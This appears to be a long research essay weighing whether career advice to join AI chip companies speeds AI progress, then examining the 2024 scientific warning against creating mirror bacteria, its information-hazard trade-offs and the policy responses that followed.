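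*What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*, the 2021 forum post, shows how the advice can influence someone. A graduate student working near quantum computing hardware came across an earlier 80,000 Hours article and spent about 100 hours looking into AI hardware. The student preferred to work in industry for perhaps five years, on quantum computing or photonics (chips that process information with light), and then apply to run a government research programme. The student also noted that hardware work could accelerate AI without making anything safer. If someone like this joined an AI chip company, the advice might have added a person to the field who would otherwise have stayed in quantum computing.

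### How many specialists there are

In mid-2023, Grunewald estimated that the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 were doing other work on compute governance. He counted only people motivated by threats to humanity's survival. He asked around, tallied the people he knew of, and allowed for some he had missed.

The numbers are now out of date, but nobody seems to have published a newer count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety as a whole grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If the number of Grunewald's specialists grew at the same rate, there would be between 35 and 90 of them.

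That range fits the other evidence reasonably well. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed how countries could verify each other's use of AI chips. It calls the field "still tiny" and says a single person with the right skills could make a difference. A field small enough to fit in one room probably is short of people, though the post is a recruitment appeal and may play up the shortage.

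### What thirty more engineers would change

Suppose career advice sends 30 extra people into chip companies, and they all stay for ten years. At the end of its 2026 fiscal year, NVIDIA had about 42,000 employees, 31,000 of them in research and development. AMD, its main rival in graphics chips, had about 31,000 employees in December 2025. If the same share of AMD's staff work in research and development, the two companies together have about 54,000 research and development employees.

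The table applies the earlier equation to fields of different sizes. The last two sizes are invented, because NVIDIA's research staff also work on software, games and cars, and companies don't usually publish how many people design their AI chips.

| Field that the 30 people join | People already in it | Ten years of progress arrive sooner by (*λ* = 0.5) | The same, with *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
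| Research staff at NVIDIA and AMD | 54,000 | 1 day | 2 days |
| Research staff at NVIDIA | 31,000 | 2 days | 4 days |
| Designers of one company's AI chips | 5,000 | 11 days | 22 days |
| Researchers on an unconventional kind of chip | 300 | 5 or 6 months | 11 months |

For NVIDIA, even these small figures are probably too high, because the company has enough money to hire and would have filled many of the posts anyway. NVIDIA (2026) reported spending $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to 26 April, 58% more than a year earlier. That is about $200,000 per research employee, including equipment and other costs, so 30 of them cost about $6 million a quarter. Over the year, NVIDIA's quarterly research budget grew by an average of roughly $6 million a day. Chips are also only one source of progress in AI, so improving them two days sooner would bring powerful AI forward by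 less than two days.

The possible benefit is much larger. If only three of the 30 end up in compute governance, joining a field of 90 people for ten years, they bring its progress forward by about two months, while the 27 who stay in industry bring chip progress forward by two days or less. A day of progress in one field doesn't necessarily matter as much as a day in the other, but a day of chip progress would have to matter about thirty times as much as a day of progress in compute governance before the advice did net harm.

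If nobody comes back from industry, no benefit offsets the two days. So for ordinary jobs at large chip companies, the more serious risk is that the advice achieves nothing.

### What limits the supply of AI chips

Extra designers can speed AI up much only if a lack of good designs is holding it back. In 2026, the shortages were mostly of other things. NVIDIA, at least, wasn't short of money. Its revenue in the April quarter was $81.6 billion, up 85% from a year earlier.

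NVIDIA designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. It buys finished silicon wafers from TSMC and Samsung, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. It also depends on advanced packaging that joins the processor and memory into one unit. According to its filing, it may pay premiums or deposits to secure supplies in periods of growth, which makes sense for a company that has plenty of money but limited access to factory capacity.

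Suppliers described the same shortage. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all the memory it would make in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that the big cloud companies saw TSMC's output as their bottleneck and that a new factory takes two to three years to build.

Electricity limits a later step, running the chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked data centres with power. Nadella and Wei could both be right, since a company in one place may be waiting for a grid connection while another waits for chips.

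Parts of the industry are also short of skilled workers. In 2023, the American semiconductor trade association forecast that the industry would add 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them could go unfilled. The association wants government help with training, so it has a reason to forecast a high number, and many of those jobs are for technicians. Even so, if factories can't find staff, training people to run them might increase the supply of chips more than training designers would.

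Thirty extra designers at NVIDIA can help get more computation out of each wafer and each unit of electricity, which is worth more when both are scarce. But they can't make TSMC's factories produce more wafers, and shortages of wafers and electricity limit how quickly a better design can reach data centres in large numbers.

### Where a few people could matter

The last row of the table is the main exception to this reassuring calculation. Some researchers are trying to build AI chips that work quite differently from today's, for instance by computing with light, and only a few hundred people may be working on any one approach.

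Most unconventional chips will probably never compete with ordinary ones. A new kind of chip needs factories that can make it and software that runs on it, while NVIDIA says more than 7.5 million developers already use its software tools. But thirty people who join a project that succeeds might have more effect than thousands of engineers at NVIDIA, so it is safest for advisers not to suggest working on unconventional chips just to gain experience.

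The Berkeley workshop's appeal for recruits asks for specialists in silicon photonics and analogue circuits, who could help with verification but also belong to the communities that work on unconventional chips. Hiring people who already have these skills takes them away from work on faster chips, at least for a while, but funding new doctorates in photonics would add people who could work on either verification or faster chips.

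Security features could also speed up AI. The encrypted connections that might limit the size of a cluster could also prevent model theft, which gives AI companies a reason to want them. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that Google already checks remotely that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, and that some companies use similar technology to train AI across several users without exposing their data. These features let companies use AI where they otherwise wouldn't have trusted it, though they don't usually make a chip faster, and encryption tends to slow it down slightly.

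Some supporters consider this an advantage. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, argues in *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* that better verification would ease the tension between security and the spread of AI. People who want hospitals and small businesses to have good AI will welcome that. But wider use also brings in revenue that AI companies can spend on larger models, so it may not appeal to people who want those companies to earn less and grow more slowly.

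Government mandates for such features could have the opposite effect. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that mandatory tracking or throttling could create vulnerabilities and reduce demand. After American legislators proposed mandatory chip features, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether NVIDIA's H20 chips had built-in weaknesses, which discouraged customers from buying them. The company also says export controls helped its competitors by shutting it out of China's data centre market. NVIDIA has an interest in saying so, but Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips do have more reason to hire chip designers at home. If export controls lead thousands of engineers to enter the Chinese industry, they affect the pace of chip development far more than any career adviser does.

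### Eleven answers about capabilities jobs

Taking a job at NVIDIA to learn about hardware is one case of a broader dilemma for people worried about AI. For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people with a range of views whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. Eleven replied. Their answers are undated, though one cites conference figures from 2021. Most are about AI companies rather than chip companies.

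Three experts were firmly against it, for different reasons. Expert 3 thinks some safety problems will take years to solve however advanced the AI available to researchers, so faster progress leaves less time to solve them. Expert 5 sees no plan for surviving AGI, and objects especially to publishing advances and to making AI look exciting or profitable, which draws in more people and companies. Expert 9 argues that a few top researchers account for a large share of progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up safety work and slows capabilities.

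Experts 3 and 5 allow some exceptions for companies that keep their research secret, but these wouldn't help a chip designer much. Even if NVIDIA keeps a design secret, it makes its money by selling the chip, and anyone who can buy the chip gets the benefit.

Two experts were much less worried. Expert 10 thinks speeding up capabilities is bad, but that one engineer's effect is usually small and easily outweighed by what the engineer learns and the influence they gain. Expert 8 notes that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person adds only one part in 6,000. Expert 8 also thinks the line between safety and capabilities is too blurred to guide most decisions, and wants people who care about the risks spread throughout the field, where they can influence how others behave.

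Experts 8 and 9 disagree partly because one is thinking of an average researcher and the other of an exceptional one. 80,000 Hours says hardware won't suit most people, so those who take its advice may be better than average. But even if each of the 30 engineers contributed as much as ten ordinary ones, they would bring NVIDIA's progress forward by less than three weeks over ten years.

The other six gave conditional answers. Expert 2 would accept safety research that also advances capabilities, since a complete solution probably needs some research of that kind. Expert 7 would be sceptical by default but make exceptions for work with another large benefit. Expert 11 cares most about whether the leading AI companies can trust one another, and thinks that someone able to improve those relationships can justify a capabilities job, but that people who can't judge whether they are improving them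 should stay out of capabilities research.

Experts 1 and 6 disagree about the most important question for hardware careers, which is whether the skills people gain justify work that advances AI capabilities. Expert 6 lists improving hardware among the kinds of work likely to bring AGI sooner, and would avoid such work unless it has a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards, "even if there is a learning or career upside". 80,000 Hours suggests NVIDIA because of that upside. Expert 1 thinks that, for a junior employee, the skills probably do more good than the contribution to capabilities does harm, and is more worried about senior jobs such as raising money or creating hype for an AI company.

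Based on the figures above, Expert 1 is probably right about an ordinary junior job at NVIDIA, as long as the employee has a realistic chance of leaving. Expert 6's caution makes more sense for a small team working on a new kind of chip.

Several experts worry about how such a job affects the person who takes it. Expert 4 wouldn't be surprised if someone joined an AI company to learn, made friends there, and ended up dismissing the risks without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This expert would support taking the job only if the person keeps friends who worry about AI and continues to read about the dangers. Expert 10 adds that people should avoid becoming financially or psychologically dependent on the job.

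### Learning about hardware elsewhere

When Grunewald wrote his review, someone who wanted practical experience with AI chips had few options outside industry, but there were more by 2026. The *Systems security* track of MATS's fellowship programme trains people to secure data centres and verify how their owners use them. MATS says that strong candidates have come from fields including chip design. A track like this can move people out of the chip industry, which is the least risky part of 80,000 Hours' advice.

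Small companies are also testing the technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that use NVIDIA chips. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is connecting monitoring devices to a rack of servers to check what they are doing by repeating some of their calculations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a government-funded team that tries to defeat its verification methods and publishes both the failures and the successes.

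Much of this work takes place outside the chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. People who build such a system learn about networks, tamper-proofing and cryptography. These skills are less useful than chip-design experience for speeding up AI chips. They also gain experience in the job the safety field wants them to do, so they don't have to give up an industry salary later.

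These projects can't replace NVIDIA entirely. Amodo and Lucid can probably take only a few beginners, and anyone building a location check into a future chip will still need to know how companies design chips. But much verification work no longer requires that knowledge, so an adviser could now send most newcomers to verification projects first and suggest a chip company only to those who need to learn chip design.

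## Mirror life: a warning written to discourage research

A public warning about a dangerous technology can give somebody the idea of using it. The best-known evidence for this attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. A Wall Street Journal reporter found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". Bergen, in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, takes "them" to mean chemical and biological weapons. Al-Zawahiri also wrote that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern about how simple these weapons were to make.

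In 2024 a group of scientists had to decide whether to publish a warning about mirror life, an artificial kind of life that does not exist yet. They had concluded that nobody should build it, although several of them had hoped to do so. If they said nothing, other researchers would probably keep working towards it, but a warning would tell people who had never heard of mirror life that it might be extraordinarily destructive. They published, and most of what they wrote should make the research look less attractive.

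### What the al-Qaeda memo shows

Al-Zawahiri had been reading a Western book about these weapons, and he listed what impressed him: they could be as destructive as nuclear weapons, people might not notice a germ attack for days, and defence was very difficult. An official asking for a bigger biodefence budget would make the same points. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that the American defense secretary, William Cohen, may have caught al-Zawahiri's attention. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. But Cohen's name isn't in the memo, so this is a guess.

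Al-Qaeda's interest was probably older than the memo implies. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Bin Laden called getting such weapons a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) describes the ambition as longstanding. Nearly six weeks before the memo, Sharaf-al-Din's *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (1999) reported that defendants before an Egyptian military court had confessed as much. Such confessions are poor evidence, but they make it harder to believe that the subject was new to everyone in al-Qaeda that April. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as another possible motive. Western warnings most likely steered people who already wanted to kill on a large scale towards a particular weapon.

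The warnings gave al-Qaeda much less than it needed. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started their programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to the memo, "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", and a message in June proposed searching educational institutions for one. The first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The second, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university, lost his laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. So even if a warning supplied the idea, al-Qaeda still relied on others to train its staff, and it never found anyone good enough.

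### What mirror life is

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. All known life uses the same forms, with right-handed DNA and proteins built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Ordinary life can't evolve into mirror life, because an organism with only some of its molecules reversed wouldn't work. A mirror bacterium would therefore have to be made in a laboratory.

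James Smith, who helped write the warning, explained the danger to 80,000 Hours by comparing the immune system to a glove. It recognises germs partly through receptors that fit their molecules, much as a right-handed glove fits a right hand but fits a left hand badly or not at all. If mirror bacteria could grow in someone's body, the immune system might hardly react. Smith pointed out that children who lack just one important part of the immune system often die young of ordinary infections.

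*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the warning published in Science, argues that animals and plants would have the same weakness. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also leave mirror bacteria alone, which could then spread through the environment and keep infecting people from there. Antibiotics might save some patients and engineered crops might protect some of the food supply, but these measures could not protect a whole ecosystem such as a rainforest.

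Adamala and colleagues claim only that they cannot rule this out. They see little to gain from creating mirror organisms, since chemists can make the useful mirror-image molecules by other means. They also distrust built-in safeguards, because laboratories have accidents and someone else could remove the safeguards later. They conclude that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe.

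Much of this is extrapolation. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria, And Are They A Threat To Humanity*. The British government's scientific advisers met to discuss mirror life in January 2025. According to the meeting's record, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026), people won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life comes into being. The public therefore has to rely on expert judgement more than usual, so it matters who the experts were.

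### Who signed, and how they reached their view

The warning had 38 authors in nine countries, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria*. They included immunologists, ecologists and two Nobel laureates, but the most persuasive were those who had wanted to build mirror life. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, had promoted the idea in *Regenesis*, a book he wrote with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says that the book presented mirror life as a sealed-off system that would not affect other organisms, and that early discussion of the idea was enthusiastic.

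Silence in 2024 would have left the enthusiasts' account of mirror life as the one that students and funders were most likely to read. The danger was also already public. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the American National Academies, Smith (2025) cited a 1992 letter in Science and a 2010 WIRED article that had both mentioned it. Anyone looking for a weapon could have found them, but most of the scientists who needed the warning had taken no notice.

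Smith joined in the middle of 2024 and coordinated a working group with the biologists John Glass and Jack Szostak, and the paper came out that December. Six months is a short time for a claim this large. But the group asked leading specialists to find a flaw in the argument, and Smith says they couldn't. Most of the authors say they were sceptical at first. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a specialist who remained sceptical would presumably not have signed.

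Alongside the paper, the group released *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which spends about 300 pages on whether anyone could make mirror bacteria and what the bacteria might do. One page defends the decision to publish. It acknowledges that the release draws attention to something destructive, and that publicity isn't always the best response to a threat. But it argues that well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably create mirror bacteria eventually, with public money and without knowing the risk. It also argues that success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people and a large budget. Publication could therefore help funders avoid supporting dangerous work while giving terrorists little they could use soon.

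### Making a goal less attractive

Cohen used a bag of sugar to show his audience that a small amount of a biological weapon would kill a city. Al-Zawahiri concluded from warnings like this that such weapons were powerful and easy to make. The Science paper also describes mirror life as enormously powerful, but says it is at least a decade away and would need large investments. The organism would also threaten whoever released it. Some AI founders, frightened by warnings about superintelligence, hoped to control it before a rival did, but nobody could hope to control a mirror epidemic.

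The signatures probably discourage researchers more than the argument does. The promises Van Lente described gained force as more people repeated them, but here respected people withdrew a promise. A student who wants to build a mirror cell must now find a supervisor in a field whose leaders have said nobody should do it.

Adamala and colleagues also recommended that governments and institutions not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders announce they won't support it. They wanted to stop the production of a few major components and to consider monitoring sales of some materials. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror-image molecules for research or medicine, and said most work on synthetic cells should continue. This made the warning easier to follow, because a chemist could give up the distant goal of mirror bacteria and keep her laboratory, her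 students and most of her grants.

### What governments and scientists did next

The response was quick for a danger that doesn't exist yet. MacKenzie and colleagues list most of the early steps, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* covers events up to a meeting in Singapore in late September 2026.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
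| January 2025 | British government | Held an expert meeting chaired by its chief scientific adviser | None |
| June and September 2025 | Scientists in Paris and Manchester | Held conferences on the risks | None |
| September 2025 | Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety | Endorsed the paper's recommendations | Advice |
| February 2026 | An American and a Chinese arms control organisation | Jointly called for international rules | Advice |
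| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | Recommended a global forum to develop rules | Advice |
| July 2026 | American government | Barred federal money for creating mirror organisms | Binding on federal funding |

UNESCO's bioethics committee also called for a worldwide moratorium. Like the Science paper, the UN advisers distinguished between mirror molecules and mirror life. In the passage that the United Nations University (UNU) reproduces, they call the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

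The American rule is the only one in the table that can stop a project. It is part of a wider policy on risky biology, which the government released on 28 July under an earlier executive order, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy itself, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), mentions mirror organisms in a footnote. The Science paper very probably led to the footnote, but the policy would have existed without the paper. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that the policy takes effect in mid-November. It does not cover privately funded work, and no treaty forbids making mirror life.

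Private funders have mostly paid for discussion. Open Philanthropy, which had supported the original work, joined the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison in backing the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs. The fund helped to pay for an American meeting that drew more than 125 people. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that they discussed how to govern the science rather than whether anyone should do it. In Japan, researchers who build synthetic cells held their own symposia and showed a video message from Smith, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*.

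### Whether the research has slowed

Nobody seems to have measured whether the warning reduced research. No one has published a count of grants, projects or researchers before and after December 2024. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says that the warning tempered enthusiasm, but gives no figures.

The best evidence comes from the researchers behind the warning. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that they don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Smith said that everyone who had talked of making mirror life had joined the discussion and now opposed making it. If so, the warning persuaded the whole of a very small field. But both statements come from people who want them to be true, and who would not know about a project that continued in secret.

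A count of publications would be hard to interpret, because the warning itself must have led to more papers that mention mirror life. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a way to detect mirror bacteria with fluorescent dyes, and *Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* looks at an antibiotic. A useful study would have to separate work meant to create a mirror organism from work meant to guard against one, and compare both with a neighbouring subject such as ordinary synthetic cells. Even then, there would be so few projects meant to create a mirror organism that one cancelled grant could look like a trend.

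Less than two years is also too short to judge a warning about something at least ten years away. Meanwhile, some of the work that could make a mirror bacterium easier to build has continued, as the authors said it should. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It isn't a mirror cell, and by most definitions it isn't alive, but the Straits Times article lists it among the advances that may leave less time to act than scientists first thought.

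### The objections of mirror-image chemists

Chemists who make mirror-image molecules could lose a lot from a poorly designed ban. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so drugs made from them can be long-lasting. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and one of these medicines, etelcalcetide, consists almost entirely of such amino acids. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes some of the largest mirror-image molecules, argued in Nature in 2025 that a distant threat from mirror-image organisms should not stop this research.

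Adamala and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they want research on the molecules to continue. The dispute is about how early to draw the line. Better methods for making large mirror-image molecules would lead to better drugs, but would also remove some of the obstacles to making a mirror cell. The Straits Times article reports that scientists have no consensus on where a red line should go, and suggests increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a living organism. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by two founding members of the American government's biosecurity advisory board, proposes that scientists answer a series of questions before any experiment that could do serious harm, including whether the work addresses a problem that humanity needs to solve.

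Smith replies that limits on research have to apply well before anyone creates a mirror organism. He cites human embryo editing, where scientists had a norm against making edited babies but were free to develop almost everything needed to make them, and one scientist made them anyway. He also argues that a pause is easier to correct than a mistake, because researchers can start again if mirror life turns out to be harmless but can't make a published method secret again.

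That is a good argument for a pause on anything whose main use is to build a mirror organism. It is less convincing for methods that drug companies need, because the delay would harm patients, and researchers might wait decades for evidence that mirror life is safe. According to the British advisers, some of that evidence can't exist until somebody makes mirror life, so a temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

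### Whether the publicity raised interest

The warning did attract some attention of the wrong kind. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* cites the Science paper, criticises the discussion for concentrating on the dangers, and calls mirror bacteria a "groundbreaking frontier" with "exciting opportunities". This is one review article rather than a research programme, but it shows that a warning can prompt a reader to make the opposite case. A student might read the review without reading the warning.

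The message also got simpler as it spread. The Science paper calls the harm plausible and its analysis uncertain. A report on a 2025 lecture by David Relman, one of its authors, was headlined *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* and included an estimate that scientists could make them in ten to 30 years for about half a billion dollars. Smith gave 80,000 Hours a similar range, up to $1 billion, and called mirror life the worst biological threat he had seen described. That is far more than al-Qaeda's $4,000, but a government or a billionaire could afford it. An organiser who wanted to discourage research would do better to say that making mirror life is very expensive, without giving a figure.

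A weapon that would also kill its owner should appeal to very few people. Aum Shinrikyo might have been interested, since it expected the apocalypse. A government might want such a weapon as a threat it never meant to carry out. In 2001, Bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, though he had no credible weapon of either kind.

The authors' best reply is that a malicious group would find it very hard to do all the work alone. Al-Qaeda could look for an anthrax specialist because universities and laboratories had been training them for a century, but there are no specialists in making mirror bacteria because nobody has ever made one. A malicious group would need other scientists to develop the methods first, and the warning was meant for those scientists. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* similarly argues that the world can avoid the threat only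 if everyone knows about it.

This reply will get weaker if AI systems can do more of the work. Smith thinks the usual estimate of ten to 30 years doesn't fully allow for AI, and Amodei argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful model could shorten the time considerably. A group would then need fewer experts and could make more use of a public description of the danger. But scientists can't withdraw the warning now, and AI companies could hardly have been asked to block help with a threat they didn't know about.

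### Recruiting people to work on prevention

The campaign is now doing some field-building too. Smith told 80,000 Hours that perhaps ten people worked full-time on the risks of mirror bacteria, and that a newcomer could become their country's leading expert on mirror life policy within weeks or months. A commenter on a forum post announcing the technical report hoped for a wider effect, because biosecurity specialists usually keep their worst fears secret and outsiders find it hard to care about a danger that nobody will describe. Another commenter replied that the public already had examples, such as the dispute over making viruses more dangerous.

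A policy expert on mirror life learns about treaties, funding rules and immunology, none of which would help much in building a mirror bacterium. MacKenzie and colleagues say that scientists could test their detection method on ordinary DNA, some of which naturally twists to the left, so that work wouldn't require dangerous skills either. Machine-learning bootcamps for AI safety researchers, however, teach skills that are also useful for building AI systems.

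Research on defences is riskier. The Science paper suggests studying how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, provided that nobody makes mirror bacteria or their key components and that researchers work on countermeasures openly, with international partners. Those conditions are sensible, but a growing programme would need larger and more complicated mirror molecules, and people who can make them. Apparently nobody in the field is trying to build the organism, so even five or six such people would be a large addition. Funders can avoid most of that risk by hiring immunologists, lawyers and detection specialists first.
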